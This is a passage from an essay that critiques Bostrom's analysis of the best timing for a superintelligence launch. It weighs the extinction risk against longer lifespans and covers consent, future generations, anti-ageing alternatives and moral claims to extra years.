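which is below even Hubinger's estimate of the danger. With the model's constant death rate the limit would be 36%, but only because that rate kills nearly two-thirds of 30-year-olds before they reach 70.

The full cup allows some large gambles. If a successful launch also made each year twice as good, the highest acceptable risk for the woman of 30 would be 53%. A man of 75 would have nothing that counts to gain or lose, so on this view he should be indifferent to a launch at any level of risk.

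Bostrom thinks the full cup view seems plausible because people confuse age with what usually comes with it, such as illness, loneliness and a bleak future. If medicine restored people's health and their friends lived on, he sees no reason why extra years should stop being valuable at 70. He also cites the very old patients in Tsevat's study, most of whom would give up hardly any time for better health.

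This explanation does not cover everyone who holds something like the full cup view. MacLean stipulated that people in both of his imagined worlds had rich lives, and he still thought that a hundred years added little to eighty. Tsevat's patients were asked about a single year, and their strong wish to live through it is weak evidence about the value of the next thousand. But Bostrom's argument counts heavily against a fixed figure of 70, because a healthy person of 75 with unfinished plans plainly has something to lose.

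### Killing 97% of people for certain

Bostrom notes that x could stand for the share of people a launch would kill, instead of the chance that it would kill everyone. One reader pointed out that a scheme that killed 97% of humanity and gave the other 3% lives of 1,400 years would score the same in the simple model as a gamble with a 97% chance of killing everybody. Hardly anyone would accept the scheme, so the reader doubted that anyone should accept the gamble. The gamble even seems worse, because the scheme's survivors could have descendants.

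Bostrom replied that the model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not what risk is acceptable. He also suggested that killing people might differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers were the same. Choosing the victims by lot would give everyone equal chances but leave survivors and victims with very unequal lives.

The point about inequality is fair. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's test is to consider what officials would do if they could read the victims' names in advance. Officials who read the list for the 97% scheme would refuse the scheme whoever was on it. If they could see the gamble's outcome in advance, they would refuse the gamble only if everyone was going to die. The test therefore rules out the scheme but does not settle whether to take the gamble.

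His other distinction gives less support to a launch. A developer who released a system knowing that it might kill everyone would be doing more than allowing progress to continue. If people died, the developer would have killed them, just as the plant's operator would have killed the plant's neighbours.

### The missing patient

In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit, who works on AI safety, objected to the comparison with surgery because patients choose whether to have an operation, while in Bostrom's analysis a planner who adds up life-years decides for everyone. He added that people also want things that life-years don't measure, such as happy lives for their children, a world that doesn't end, and a world they can understand.

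Bostrom answered that one can work out the consequences of a choice without saying who should make it, just as a doctor can give a patient figures to help them decide. He agreed that people care about their children, which favours a later launch, but said they also care about their parents, which favours an earlier one. He thought the wish for the world not to end belonged in an analysis that includes future generations. He added that most people already don't understand their devices, and that AI might explain the world to them.

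The first answer is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation. But a surgical patient risks only her own life, and her consent does not allow the surgeon to operate on anyone else. The risk from a launch that might kill everyone cannot be limited to those who consent, and it would fall even on people who would refuse the extra centuries.

The mathematician Olle Häggström's main complaint in *Full speed ahead!* is that the paper leaves out consent, an omission he calls "shockingly elitist". He accepts that requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for at least a solid majority of the world's population. He expects that most people would refuse even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He calls it a kind of paternalism to override them on the ground that they are confused about their own interests.

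His prediction about what people would accept is a guess, though the coin toss makes it plausible. Majority support would make a launch more legitimate than a decision by a few companies. But a vote could not waive the claims of those who voted against the launch, any more than a vote among the plant's neighbours could. About a quarter of the world's people are also children, who generally can't vote.

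### People who do not exist yet

Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. Bostrom himself argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that if those generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they reduce the risk of extinction. Häggström faults him for first publishing an analysis that considers only existing people, since a reckless launch might leave no time to publish one that includes future generations.

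Another commenter on the paper pointed out that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to stake humanity's survival on tiny chances of immortality. Bostrom replied that he was working out one part of a more complicated ethical view and did not think only existing people mattered. He also thought government spending fitted a concern for present citizens better than equal concern for everyone who might ever live. The commenter accepted this, but said that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether any exist.

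The evidence on what people want is mixed. One participant cited a study by Schubert and colleagues, which found that people asked a plain question about human extinction did not judge it uniquely bad. But a modest concern for later generations is enough to delay the launch considerably. In the example where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations could wait about 19.6 years instead of 9.4. The risk at launch would then fall from 19% to 6%.

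A February 2026 commentary, *Nick Bostrom: Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also lists the neglect of humanity's continuation as one of the paper's two biggest weaknesses. The other is that a launch might lead to something worse than extinction, such as permanent rule by a tyrant. The simple model can include this risk. If 1,400 years of misery are as bad as 1,400 good years are good, each percentage point of that risk uses up two points of the 97% limit.

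### Longer lives without superintelligence

The simple model also assumes that only superintelligence could make lives much longer. Bostrom accepts that effective anti-ageing medicine could postpone the best launch date considerably. He says that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years, because most people now alive would live to benefit. But he does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, and readers complained about this.

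The probability matters a great deal to the limit. Suppose there is a 25% chance that ordinary research will give people now alive 1,400 years without superintelligence. Their life expectancy without a launch is then

0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 1,400 = 380 years,

and the limit falls from 97% to 73%. With an even chance it falls to 49%. A 25% chance of such a breakthrough may be far too generous, but an analysis that recommends haste should say what it assumes.

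### Whether anyone is owed the extra centuries

A launch can look like a good bet for every individual, whereas the plant was a bad bet for its oldest neighbours. On the simple model, an 80-year-old with 5 years left gains expected years at any risk below 99.6%, and a newborn with 73 years left does so at any risk below 94.8%. Someone who judges proposals by each person's prospects and thinks all years count equally therefore has a strong reason to favour a launch even at a 50% risk.

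But the people at risk already have a claim that others not kill them, whether or not they want to live to 1,400. That claim protects the time they would otherwise have had. A man who wants only the forty years he would ordinarily have left, and would refuse the treatment, has the claim in full. If a failed launch killed him, the good odds for other people, or even for him, would not show that he had released anyone from the duty not to kill him.

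Nobody has a similar claim to the extra centuries that superintelligence might bring. If nobody launches it, people will die when they would have died anyway, so nobody will have taken years from them. Those who don't die young will also have had a normal lifespan, because a span that nobody has ever had is not yet normal.

Those who die young are a harder case. A woman of 30 with an incurable cancer has a claim to help towards a normal lifespan, and superintelligence might find a cure. If Masny is right that justice can require a society to develop new treatments, a government that never looked for one might wrong her. But she is owed only reasonable help, not whatever would save her. Thomson's violinist had no right to use somebody else's kidneys, even though he needed them to live. Similarly, the woman may take an experimental drug that has an even chance of killing her, but she can't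 ask the hospital to put it in the city's water supply.

A ban on superintelligence would stop people who were trying to find cures, so it is harder to justify than a decision not to fund their work. A government that imposed one would owe the sick a serious search for safer treatments, and a ban that lasted after the danger had passed would be harder still to defend. While the danger lasts, though, the developers have no more right to expose other people to it than the woman has to drug the city, and stopping them does not wrong the patients who hoped to benefit.
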